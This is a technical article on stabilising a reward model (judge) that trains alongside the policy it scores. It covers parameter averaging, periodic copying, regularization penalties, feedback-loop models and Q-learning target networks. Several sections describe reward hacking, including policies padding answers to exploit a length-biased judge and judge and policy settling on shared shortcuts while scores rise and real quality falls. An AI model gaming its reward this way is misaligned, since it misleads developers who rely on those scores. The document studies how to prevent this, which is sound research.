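# Slowing a Learning Judge: Parameter Averaging and Regularization of the Model That Gives the Reward

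## Why a judge that keeps learning can drift with the agent it rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes outputs, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*. The *judge* is a model whose scores, preferences or answers serve as the policy's reward. Developers use judges mostly for tasks where no program can check the result, such as writing an essay or summarizing research.

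Some developers now train the judge during the same run as the policy. The two models can then drift together, so scores rise while the real quality of the outputs stalls. One remedy is to make the judge that gives the reward change slowly, for example by averaging its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over many past versions. The idea predates language-model judges and goes back to target networks, slowly updated copies of a model that researchers used to stabilize deep Q-learning.

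### How a judge's scores change a policy

The commonest kind of judge is a reward model, a language model with an added output that gives each answer a single number. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. They then fit the reward model so that its scores, R, predict the labels:

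P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(second) − R(first)))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 1 in favor of the first answer corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler prefers it, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones in the data can raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with why people preferred those answers.

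The policy learns only from the judge's scores. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the judge scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Over thousands of steps, features that correlate with high scores become more common in the policy's writing.

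Most runs also hold the policy near its starting point with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible outputs. To compute it, one draws outputs from the first model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the first model and its probability under the second. The divergence is zero when the models agree, and it grows as the first model produces more outputs that are rare under the second. If the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model puts 90% on one of them, the divergence of the trained model from the starting one is about 0.37. In the recipe from Wolf and his coauthors, an answer's reward is the judge's score minus a constant times the answer's log ratio.

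### Why a fixed judge becomes unreliable

Suppose the longer of two answers in a judge's training data was usually better because it held more information. The judge then scores longer answers higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this example to explain how a judge fails outside its data. The rule works for lengths within the range of the training set. Past some length, extra words stop helping, but the judge has no examples there and its score keeps going up.

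Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To see how much of the gain in reward came from something other than length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is uncertain because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the share rose to 15%. On two other datasets it was 27% and 53%, so the bias varies considerably with the task.

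Padding an answer to please such a judge is a mild case of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as behavior that maximizes the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. A related term, overoptimization, refers to the stage of training at which this starts to lower real quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which true reward strictly decreases as measured reward increases.

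True reward is hard to observe when it depends on human opinion, so Gao and his coauthors built a simulation in which they could read it off. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human labelers. Its score is the *gold reward*, which counts as the truth in the simulation. Smaller judges learned from its labels, and policies then trained against the smaller judges. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller judge's score continued upward. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

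gold reward = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the judge. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. Larger judges had a smaller b and so a later peak. A KL penalty on the policy did not help in this setup beyond what stopping early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

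The same rise and fall appears with newer judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a judge that reasons before giving a verdict reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. *Cooper* (2025) reports a more abrupt change in mathematics training. Around step 120, the reward from a fixed judge jumped to nearly its maximum of 1.0, and the policy's accuracy on test problems dropped from 58% to below 52%.

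Starting with a more accurate judge would delay this problem, but the judge would still have to score kinds of output that were absent from its training data. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generators, attributes the problem to the judge's lack of supervision on the new kinds of output that optimization produces. The policy keeps producing such outputs as it trains, and a fixed judge doesn't learn from them.

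### How updating the judge closes a loop

The obvious response is to train the judge on the policy's new outputs. Gao and his coauthors estimate the benefit from their curve. Suppose that developers split a run that covers a total distance d into k rounds and train a fresh judge before each. Every round then covers a distance d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Summed over the k rounds, this comes to

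gold reward = d (a − b log d + b log k)

so refreshing the judge adds b·d·log k. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay the same, which amounts to assuming that each new judge is as sound as the first. It also cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

The assumption that the judges are equally sound can fail because the new judge learns from outputs that the old judge helped to shape. In the length example, the policy writes almost nothing but long answers after some training, and developers gather these to update the judge. If people label the new pairs, they can mark down the padded answers and the judge can improve, but it gets little practice at telling good short answers from bad ones because the new data contain few short answers. If the judge itself supplies the labels,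 they repeat its preference for length without correction, the update strengthens that preference, and the policy's next answers are even longer.

The second route is attractive because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), for instance, alternates between updating the policy and the judge, and trains the judge on comparisons among policy outputs without new human annotation. A method like this can adapt the judge to the policy's current style, but it brings the judge closer to what people want only if the comparisons contain information that the judge lacked.

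*Judge drift* is a change in the judge's standards that does not bring it closer to true quality. It is hard to notice from inside a training run because scores rise both when the policy improves and when the judge becomes easier to satisfy. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) writes that once both models adapt, the policy no longer optimizes a fixed objective, since each update to one model changes the conditions under which the other learns. Wang and her coauthors write in their literature survey that updating the evaluator narrows the gap between its training data and the policy's outputs, but that without outside grounding the evaluator and policy can settle on shared shortcuts.

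There is also an argument for letting the judge change quickly. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a judge to tell the policy's answers from a set of reference answers, and reward the policy when its answers pass for references. If the policy's answers were all too long, the judge could learn to identify them by length, and its next update would lower their scores. Once the policy matches the references on length, length stops being informative and the judge has to find a deeper difference. On this account, a changing judge gives the policy a curriculum. This depends largely on the reference answers, which stay the same however much the two models change. Without fixed references, the training loop has no comparable pressure toward deeper differences.

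### Three arrangements of judge and policy

The risk of drift, and the ways of slowing it, depend on how closely the judge and the policy are connected.

In the loosest arrangement, the judge is a separate reward model that developers retrain in rounds. The latest policy generates new pairs of answers, people or a gold reward model label them, and a new judge learns from the labels before the policy trains again. The judge then stays fixed for thousands of policy steps. Wolf and colleagues study this case and start every new judge from the same untrained checkpoint, so one judge is linked to the next only if developers keep old data or combine old judges with the new one.

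A second arrangement continually updates a separate judge alongside the policy. The judge of Bou and colleagues learns from nearly every batch of policy outputs, but the training program skips its updates when its recent accuracy is too high, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. In their last experiment, they also mix older policy outputs into the judge's training data so that it does not forget how to recognize strategies the policy has dropped.

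The judge is most closely tied to the policy when it is made from the policy's own parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, the policy network itself scores outputs on tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves its judging and writing jointly. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that ranks its own answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Its developers continuously update the judging side with results from tasks that have checkable answers, which grounds it in evidence from outside the loop, and they want its standards to shift "in lockstep with the policy's evolution." Where the two roles share parameters, an update meant to improve the writing also alters the judging, unless developers keep a separate copy for the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) keeps such a copy, taken from the policy before training,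 and never updates it, although the criteria it applies change on a schedule.

### Four ways to slow the judge

Most methods that slow a judge distinguish between two versions of it. The *online judge* is the newest version, which every training update changes. The *target judge* changes more slowly and gives the reward.

With periodic copying, the target judge stays frozen for a set number of training steps, the refresh period M, and then copies all of the online judge's parameters at once. The standard used to reward the policy therefore stays fixed between copies but can change abruptly at each one.

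An exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the jumps with small steps. After each update, the program blends a fraction α of the online judge's parameters, φ, into the target judge's parameters, φ̄:

φ̄ ← (1 − α) φ̄ + α φ

The fraction α is the mixing rate, and each older version of the judge counts for a fixed proportion less than the one after it. A reported value such as 0.99 is usually the share that the target keeps, which corresponds to a mixing rate of 0.01. Bou and his coauthors use this method, which they call Polyak averaging, in their final experiment.

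Developers can also average several distinct judges, such as those from successive rounds of retraining. They can run all the judges and average their scores, which multiplies the compute needed for judging. Or they can average the judges' parameters into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one judge.

The last method adds a penalty to the judge's training that grows as the judge's verdicts move away from those of an earlier version. The penalty is often a KL divergence, like the usual KL penalty on the policy. It slows the online judge directly, so a separate target judge becomes optional.

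Each method has a setting that runs between two extremes. At a mixing rate of 0, the target judge is frozen, so it cannot drift, but the policy eventually moves beyond the data on which the judge is reliable. At a mixing rate of 1, the target judge is the same as the online judge, so every correction and every error reaches the policy at once. Neither extreme is clearly safe, and in Sarr's toy simulation they ended at almost the same real quality. Slowing the judge is supposed to prevent *collapse*, a sudden or lasting loss of real performance that often happens while the reward stays high. But it also reduces *responsiveness*, meaning how soon the target judge reflects a real improvement in the online judge. If the online judge learns to mark down padding, a slow target will keep rewarding padded answers for some time, and the policy will keep learning to write them. How much stability a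 slower judge adds, and how much responsiveness it loses, can be partly calculated, but the rest has to be measured by experiment.

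## What averaging does to lag, noise and long-run drift

A target judge built by an exponential moving average is a weighted sum of all past and current versions of the online judge, with weights set by the mixing rate α. One can use these weights to calculate how old the target's contents are, how much random noise reaches the policy, and how far the target follows the online judge's drift. The same calculations apply to periodic copying and, with one extra assumption, to penalties.

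### The age of a moving average

At step t, the EMA update makes the new target φ̄ₜ from the previous one, φ̄ₜ₋₁, and the online judge's parameters, φₜ. Substituting the same update for φ̄ₜ₋₁, then for φ̄ₜ₋₂, and so on gives

φ̄ₜ = α φₜ + α(1 − α) φₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)² φₜ₋₂ + …

so a version k steps old has the weight α(1 − α)^k. At α = 0.04 the newest version counts for 4%, the one before it for 3.84%, and a version 50 steps old for about 0.5%. The judge from which the average started keeps a weight of (1 − α)^t after t steps. At α = 0.04 this is 1.7% after 100 steps. At α = 0.01 it is still 37%, so in a short run with a slow average, much of the reward comes from the starting judge.

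The lag, the average age of the target's contents, follows from a short argument. Each update makes the old contents one step older and reduces their share to 1 − α, while the new contents have age zero. Once the lag L has settled, it must satisfy L = (1 − α)(L + 1), which gives

L = (1 − α)/α

The lag is 24 steps at α = 0.04 and 99 steps at α = 0.01. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gives the lag as 1/α, or 25 and 100, because he counts from the next period, which he wants to forecast. A similar one-step difference arises in training, depending on whether the program scores a batch before or after it updates the target.

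The half-life is the number of steps after which a version has lost half its weight. It solves (1 − α)^n = 1/2, so n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α), or roughly 0.69/α. That is about 17 steps at α = 0.04 and 69 steps at α = 0.01. The half-life is shorter than the lag because a long tail of old versions raises the average age. At α = 0.04, versions at least 49 steps old still hold 13.5% of the weight.

All these figures are in updates of the target. If the program updates the target only every tenth training step, a mixing rate of 0.04 produces a lag of about 245 training steps.

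When the target is copied every M steps, its age runs from 0 to M − 1 and then returns to 0, so its mean age is (M − 1)/2. An EMA has the same mean lag when its mixing rate is α = 2/(M + 1). Copying every 50 steps, for example, gives a mean age of 24.5 steps, which matches an EMA with α ≈ 0.039. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) derive this match in *When Should the Teacher Move?* for a model that learns from an older version of itself, and they pair α = 0.04 with M = 50 to separate the effect of age from that of the update schedule.

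### How corrections and errors reach the policy

Suppose the online judge learns to mark down padding, and the correction lasts. After n updates, an EMA target contains a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^n of the correction. At α = 0.04, that is 87% after 50 updates. At α = 0.01, it is 39% after 50 updates, and reaching 90% takes about 229. A copied target contains none of the correction until the next copy, which transfers all of it.

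| Target judge | Lag | Half of a correction arrives after | Share after 100 steps | Variance of independent noise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 24 steps | 17 steps | 98% | 2.0% |
| EMA, α = 0.01 | 99 steps | 69 steps | 63% | 0.5% |
| Copy every 50 steps | 24.5 steps on average | 0 to 49 steps, all at once | 100% | 100% |

The lag also measures how much of the correction the policy misses in total. The missing share, summed over all later steps, is (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …, which again equals (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.04, the policy misses as much corrected reward as it would if the whole correction arrived 24 steps late. Copying every 50 steps delays the correction by 24.5 steps on average, if the correction comes at a random point in the cycle.

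Suppose instead that a bad batch throws the online judge off by one unit for a single step and the next batch corrects it. The EMA target at α = 0.04 is off by 0.04, then by 0.0384, and so on, and these errors add up to one unit over time. A target copied every 50 steps has a 1 in 50 chance of copying the error, which it then holds for 50 steps. Its expected total error is also one unit, so neither method reduces the total on average. But if harm grows with the square of the error, the EMA's expected harm is about a fiftieth of that from copying, because many small errors have a much smaller sum of squares than one large error.

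The same sum of squares determines how much random noise an average removes. If each version of the online judge carries an independent error with variance σ², the variance of the weighted sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

α² [1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α/(2 − α)

Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of lecture notes on factory quality control, derives this factor. It equals 1/49 at α = 0.04 and 1/199 at α = 0.01, so the standard deviation falls to a seventh and about a fourteenth, respectively. According to *Anytime Tail Averaging* (2019), a plain average of the last (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) values, where γ is the share kept at each update, has the same variance as the exponential average. That is 49 values at α = 0.04 and 199 at α = 0.01. A plain average of 49 versions has a mean age of 24, as does the exponential average at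 α = 0.04. The two kinds of average therefore have the same lag whenever they have the same noise, which the University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory* also finds for a series with a trend.

An EMA is close to the best possible compromise between lag and noise. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging weights that decrease linearly with a version's age leave the least noise for a given lag. At a lag of 24, these weights reach zero after 73 versions and leave 1.8% of the variance, compared with 2.0% for an EMA. That improvement would rarely justify storing 73 versions of a large judge, since an EMA needs only one extra set of parameters.

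An example in the Montana State notes shows how an EMA treats isolated and lasting errors differently. The measurements fluctuate around zero, and an EMA with a mixing rate of 0.25 triggers an alarm when it passes 1.13. One unusually high measurement of 2.6 raises the average only from 0.27 to 0.86, but three more positive measurements take it to 1.17 and set off the alarm. An EMA of a judge's parameters likewise reduces an isolated error and lets a persistent change through. This is useful when the change comes from better evidence, but the EMA also lets judge drift through, because drift is persistent too.

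The variance factor assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. In a judge under training they usually are not, because each version is the previous one plus a small update. If errors one step apart have correlation ρ, and the correlation falls by the same factor with every further step, the variance that remains is

α/(2 − α) × [1 + (1 − α)ρ] / [1 − (1 − α)ρ]

For α = 0.04 this is 28% at ρ = 0.9 and 80% at ρ = 0.99, against 2% for independent errors. Averaging therefore works well against errors that are brief compared with the lag, but much less well against errors that last longer. Wang and his coauthors average versions saved 500 steps apart, whose errors are more plausibly independent.

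### Steady drift

If the online judge moves by an amount v in the same direction at every step, then after a start-up period the target trails it by vL, where L is the lag. When the online judge takes its next step, this gap grows to v(L + 1), and blending then reduces it to (1 − α)v(L + 1), which equals vL. Because the gap stays constant, the target moves at the same speed as the online judge.

After 1,000 steps, the online judge has moved by 1,000v, while the averaged target has moved by 976v at α = 0.04 and by 901v at α = 0.01. After 10,000 steps, the target has moved by 9,976v and 9,901v, respectively. A target copied every 50 steps trails the online judge by 0 to 49v, and its long-run speed is also v. Both methods delay drift by roughly the lag but do not limit its total size.

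In a short run, averaging can appear to prevent drift that it only delays. After 100 steps of the same drift, a target with α = 0.01 has moved by only 37v, and one with α = 0.001 by 5v, because both still consist largely of the starting judge. An experiment has to last several times the lag to show whether averaging restrains drift or just delays it.

Guo and colleagues write that drift accumulates without bound in an EMA, whatever its mixing rate, because the older model is never frozen for a period. But when drift is steady, copying on a fixed schedule does no better, since each copy brings in all the drift that built up while the older model was frozen. A rule that can block copies, however, can break the link between the two speeds.

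If the movement is real progress, the constant gap is a cost, which developers have to balance against the reduction in noise. The expected squared distance between the target and a noise-free version of the current judge is

v² [(1 − α)/α]² + σ² α/(2 − α)

For small α, this is lowest near α = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). For a judge that improves by 0.004 noise standard deviations per step, the best averaging rate is about 0.04. If the judge improves eight times more slowly, the best rate falls to about 0.01.

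A rate slightly off the best one often adds little error. Nau forecasts a series of 99 values and measures the root mean squared error. The error is 121.8 when the forecast uses only the latest value (α = 1), 101.1 at α = 0.5, 98.4 at α = 0.3, 99.6 at α = 0.2 and 106.1 at α = 0.1. Rates from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore work about equally well for this series, and rates of 0.1 and 1 do worse.

The right balance between lag and noise also depends on how the averaged model is used. Wang and his coauthors trained language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then stored the averaged parameters at lower precision. Averages with less noise did better at 2 bits per parameter, and averages with less lag did better at 4 bits. These models were not judges, so the result does not provide a mixing rate for one, but it suggests that a judge whose scores react strongly to small parameter errors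 needs heavier averaging.

Developers can remove some of the lag while still averaging. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) adds to the EMA a fraction of the distance that the newest parameters have moved from a starting point, and shrinks that fraction over time. In fine-tuning a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected average reached better results sooner than an ordinary EMA. In a drifting judge, the same correction would bring back the drift that the lag was delaying. Neither formula accounts for whether a change made the judge more accurate, so the calculation of the best mixing rate applies only when developers have another reason to believe the judge is improving.

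### Penalties as averages

A penalty for departing from the previous version of a judge produces the same arithmetic. Let φ be the parameter value that best fits the newest data, and suppose that the training loss near it is quadratic, with curvature h. The curvature describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of φ. With a penalty of strength λ toward the previous judge b, the new judge x minimizes

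(h/2)(x − φ)² + (λ/2)(x − b)²

At the minimum the two slopes cancel, so h(x − φ) + λ(x − b) = 0. Solving for x gives

x = (1 − α) b + α φ, with α = h/(h + λ)

This is an EMA of the values that would best fit each successive batch of data. Its lag is λ/h, the ratio of the penalty to the curvature. A penalty 24 times as strong as the curvature gives α = 0.04, and one 99 times as strong gives α = 0.01.

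Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network*, derive the same blend for the estimates of future reward used in reinforcement learning. On an 8-by-8 grid planning problem, they added errors of several sizes and measured the resulting policy after 100 updates. Both too little and too much slowing hurt performance, and larger errors favored more slowing, as the balance between noise and lag predicts. The penalty affects the speed of the process, but they prove that, for the one-step version of the update, it leaves the final solution unchanged because it disappears once successive versions agree.

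When the judge has many parameters, an ordinary EMA applies the same α to all of them, while a penalty makes α depend on the curvature in each direction. For λ = 24, the lag is 2.4 steps in a direction with curvature 10 and 240 steps in a direction with curvature 0.1. The judge therefore moves quickly where the newest data strongly constrain it and slowly where they do not. The equivalence assumes that training reaches the minimum at each step, but with a neural network, developers take a limited number of gradient steps and only approximate it.

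A penalty toward one fixed early judge, b₀, has a different long-run effect. The solution is now

x = b₀ + [h/(h + λ)] (φ − b₀)

If φ moves 1,000 units away and stays there, a judge penalized for moving away from its previous version eventually covers the whole distance. With λ = 24h, a judge tied to b₀ stops after 40 units, because the pull toward b₀ grows with distance and does not reset after each update.

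This pull bounds the judge's displacement only if the opposing pull of the data has a limit. Under a purely quadratic loss it has none, so if φ moved away forever, the anchored judge would follow at 1/25 of its speed. The usual loss for reward models, the negative logarithm of the predicted preference probability, does limit the data's pull, because its slope with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1 in size. Suppose a judge has a single parameter, and changing it by one unit changes any score gap by at most one. The data then pull with a force of at most 1, and the penalty pulls back with a force of λ times the distance from b₀, so the judge can never settle more than 1/λ from b₀. A previous-version penalty instead limits each update to 1/λ, so after n updates the judge may have moved by n/λ.

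The bound also limits improvements. In the quadratic example, a previous-version penalty delays a correction, while the fixed penalty permanently blocks 96% of it. Developers could weaken the penalty or occasionally move the anchor, but each new anchor allows another displacement of up to 1/λ.

### A loop with two variables

So far the online judge has followed a path set in advance. In training, its path depends on the policy, which in turn follows the target judge. The following model is an illustration of that loop, not a published result. Let p be the amount of padding in the policy's answers, and let b be the amount to which the target judge gives its highest score. Both are measured from the ideal amount, so zero is correct. At each step,

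p′ = p + η(b − p)

b′ = b + α(gp − b)

The policy moves a fraction η of the way toward what the target rewards. After training on the policy's answers, the online judge scores the amount gp highest, and the target moves a fraction α of the way toward gp.

The number g is the gain of the loop. If g is 1, the online judge comes to accept exactly the amount of padding it sees. If g is above 1, it favors even more padding, which could happen when it labels its own training data and so strengthens its bias. If g is between 0 and 1, it accepts only part of the padding, and its remaining error shrinks. If g is negative, it overcorrects and gives its highest score to answers that are too short.

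Suppose that both variables grow by the same proportion s at each step. Substituting this into the equations gives

(s + η)(s + α) = αηg

At s = 0 the left side is αη. If g exceeds 1, the right side is larger, so the equation has a solution with positive s and the loop runs away at any mixing rate α above zero. When α is much smaller than η, the growth is about α(g − 1) per step.

With η = 0.1 and g = 1.5, the padding eventually doubles about every 16 steps when α = 1, every 53 steps when α = 0.04 and every 159 steps when α = 0.01. Making the target 100 times slower extends the doubling time only tenfold, because the policy's own speed already limits the loop at α = 1. The growing part of the error multiplies about 72-fold in 100 steps at α = 1, and about 78-fold in 1,000 steps at α = 0.01. Slowing the judge doesn't remove the problem, but it gives developers more time to detect it from outside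 evidence and stop the run.

If g is below 1, the loop corrects itself, but more slowly when the target is slower. With g = 0.5 and η = 0.1, an error eventually halves every 14 steps at α = 1 and every 146 steps at α = 0.01. Slowing the target therefore delays recovery by roughly the same factor as it delays a runaway.

Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action partly from its own earlier estimates, has a similar result. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that with smoothed targets, errors shrink by a factor of 1 − α + αγ per update instead of γ, where α is the smoothing rate and γ is the discount on future reward. The loop's growth factor for small α, 1 + α(g − 1), has the same form with g in place of γ. In Q-learning γ is below 1, so the basic update already converges when the estimates are exact, and smoothing slows it down. At γ =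 0.99, a smoothing rate of 0.1 raises the factor to 0.999 and the half-life of an error from about 69 updates to 693. Unlike γ, the gain g of a judge and policy is not guaranteed to be below 1.

At a gain of exactly 1, errors neither grow nor fade. If a random disturbance changes the policy by one unit, a share α/(α + η) of that change becomes permanent in both models. With η = 0.1, the share is 91% at α = 1 and 9% at α = 0.01. Repeated disturbances add up as a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. With the slower target (α = 0.01), this drift is about ten times smaller at any given time, but it still has no upper limit.

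Slowing is most useful when the gain is negative. The policy and judge then overshoot in turn, and the swings grow only if

|g| > 1/α + 1/η − 1

With η = 0.5, this threshold is 2 at α = 1, 26 at α = 0.04 and 101 at α = 0.01. With a gain of −3, the swings grow by about 22% per step at α = 1, where the target equals the online judge. At α = 0.04 they shrink by about 27% per step, so averaging removes the instability. At α = 0.01 the loop is also stable, but the error eventually shrinks by only 4% per step, because slowing the target past a certain point only delays recovery.

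A judge trained against fixed reference answers, such as the one Bou and colleagues used, might produce this kind of overshoot by penalizing length so strongly that the policy's answers become too short. A judge that learns from its own labels could have a gain above 1. The same mixing rate could therefore stabilize training with the first judge but only postpone failure with the second.

Lowering the gain g below 1 stabilizes a runaway loop. If a fraction w of the evidence that sets the online judge's standard comes from trusted labels that favor the correct amount of padding, the gain falls to (1 − w)g. At g = 1.5, w must exceed one third. A penalty toward a fixed, correct judge multiplies the gain by h/(h + λ), so it stabilizes the loop with g = 1.5 when λ is greater than h/2. A penalty that pulls the policy toward its starting point raises the threshold instead. If the policy moves back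 by a fraction κ of its displacement at each step, the loop runs away only when g exceeds 1 + κ/η.

### What the linear model leaves out

Averaging parameters is the same as averaging scores only when scores depend linearly on the parameters. Suppose a judge's score is the product of two parameters. One version has 2 and 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 2, so both give a score of 1. Their average has 1.25 for both parameters and gives a score of 1.56. Successive versions from one run are usually much closer together, so the error is smaller. Block and Zhang make a similar simplification when they analyze a quadratic loss. They say it does not hold for real language models, but defend it as a local approximation that is often useful in fine-tuning.

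Group relative policy optimization scores each answer relative to its group, so drift that raises every score in the group by the same amount does not change the policy's update. A small parameter change that reverses the order of two answers can matter much more. Lag and variance in the judge's parameters are therefore only rough measures of their effect on the policy.

The gain and the speed of the policy also change during training. A judge may correct small amounts of padding but reward large amounts, which would make the loop stable near the ideal and unstable farther away. A slow target could then prevent a failure altogether by keeping a temporary error from pushing the loop past the point where correction stops. The linear model cannot represent this benefit because its gain is the same at every distance. It also cannot represent abrupt failure. In one run by Guo and colleagues, in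 which the older model copied the newer one every two steps, the mean response length grew from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700 in a single step, then stayed near the limit of 8,192.

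## Target networks in Q-learning: proofs and ablations

Slow targets became standard in reinforcement learning through deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions in video games and control problems. The network trains toward targets computed partly from its own estimates, much like a judge that learns from its own verdicts. Researchers have proved conditions under which a slow target makes this process converge, and measured how training changes without one.

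### Why the target moves

Q-learning estimates how much reward an agent will collect in total if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead has a weight of γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. The update, as Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, is

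Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. Only r comes from the environment. The algorithm computes the rest from its own current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 10. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the estimate to 5.5.

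When a table stores a separate number for every state and action, this update usually doesn't change the estimates for s′. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so raising one estimate also raises the estimates for similar states. In a game, the next state usually looks much like the current one. If the update that adds 0.5 to the estimate for s also adds 0.4 to the best estimate for s′, the target rises by 0.36, and the gap between the estimate for s and the target shrinks by only 0.14.

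The update also differs from ordinary gradient descent because the program treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient, although the target depends on the same parameters. Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, point out that the resulting step is not the gradient of any objective function. No single quantity therefore has to fall during training, so the usual argument for convergence doesn't apply. An algorithm could follow the full gradient instead, but it would need two independent samples of the next state for the same state and action, which an agent can rarely get.

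### Periodic copies and soft updates

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the periodic copy with their deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen. The algorithm keeps an online network with parameters φ and a target network with parameters φ̄, and repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, then stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
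2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer.
3. For each item, it computes the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; φ̄) with the target network.
4. It takes a gradient step on φ that brings Q(s, a; φ) closer to y.
5. After every M updates, it copies φ into φ̄.

The refresh period M was 10,000 updates. Between copies, the online network faces a fixed set of answers, as in ordinary supervised learning.

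*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) replaced the copy with a moving average. Its algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), controls simulated robots through continuous actions, such as the force at a joint. Searching all such actions for the one with the highest value would be slow, so a second network proposes an action. DDPG computes the target with slow copies of both networks, each an EMA of the newest parameters. The mixing rate α was 0.001, which gives a lag of 999 updates. DQN's target is older, with a mean age of about 5,000 updates.

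### An example with two states

A standard example shows what a target network can and cannot do. A network with a single parameter w estimates the value of state A as w and the value of state B as 2w. Every reward is zero, so w = 0 gives the correct value for both states. State A always leads to state B, and training updates only the estimate for A.

The target for A is γ times the estimate for B, or 2γw. Without a target network, each update gives

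w ← w + η(2γw − w) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)] w

At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1 the factor is 1.08, so w grows by 8% per update from any nonzero start. Each increase in the estimate for A raises the estimate for B by twice as much, so the target keeps moving away from the estimate for A.

With the target frozen at w̄, the online parameter approaches the fixed value 2γw̄, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per update. After M updates and a copy, the new target equals the old one times

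2γ + (1 − η)^M (1 − 2γ)

When M is large, the second term vanishes and each refresh multiplies w by 2γ, or 1.8. Between refreshes, training looks healthy because w settles and the loss falls toward zero. The divergence appears only from one refresh to the next. w doubles about every 59 updates at M = 50 and about every 1,180 at M = 1,000, compared with every 9 without a target network. The factor stays above 1 for every M, so the target network delays the divergence but can't prevent it.

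A moving average doesn't prevent divergence either. With a soft update, the example has the same equations as the earlier loop between policy and judge, and its gain is 2γ. At α = 0.01, w eventually doubles about every 102 updates.

Different data would solve the problem. Suppose that state B ends the episode, so its target is zero, and that a share q of the updates go to B. The best fit to both targets then multiplies w at each refresh by

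2γ(1 − q) / (1 + 3q)

At γ = 0.9, this factor is below 1 if q exceeds one sixth. An agent that learned from its own complete episodes would visit A and B equally often, which gives a factor of 0.36. Training then also converges without a target network. The example diverges because the data leave out a state whose value the algorithm uses. This is an extreme case of off-policy learning, in which the training data come from a different policy than the one whose value the network estimates.

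### When a slow target converges

Most convergence proofs depend on a general version of the refresh factor 2γ. In a fully fitted update, the online network trains against a frozen target until it fits as well as it can, and the program then copies it to the target network. If this update shrinks errors, a long enough refresh period can make training converge. In the two-state example, the update enlarges errors, and no refresh period helps.

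Lee and He study a simpler task than Q-learning, estimating the value of one fixed policy. They assume that the estimates are linear in a set of features, the samples are independent, and states appear as often in the data as they do under the policy. For a moving-average target, they prove that both sets of parameters converge with probability one to the solution that the ordinary method would reach. The learning rate has to shrink over time at a suitable speed, and the mixing rate shrinks with it, so the theorem does not cover the constant mixing rates used in practice. The ordinary method also converges under these assumptions, so the result shows that a slow target preserves convergence to the same solution here, but not whether it can make a method converge that otherwise would not.

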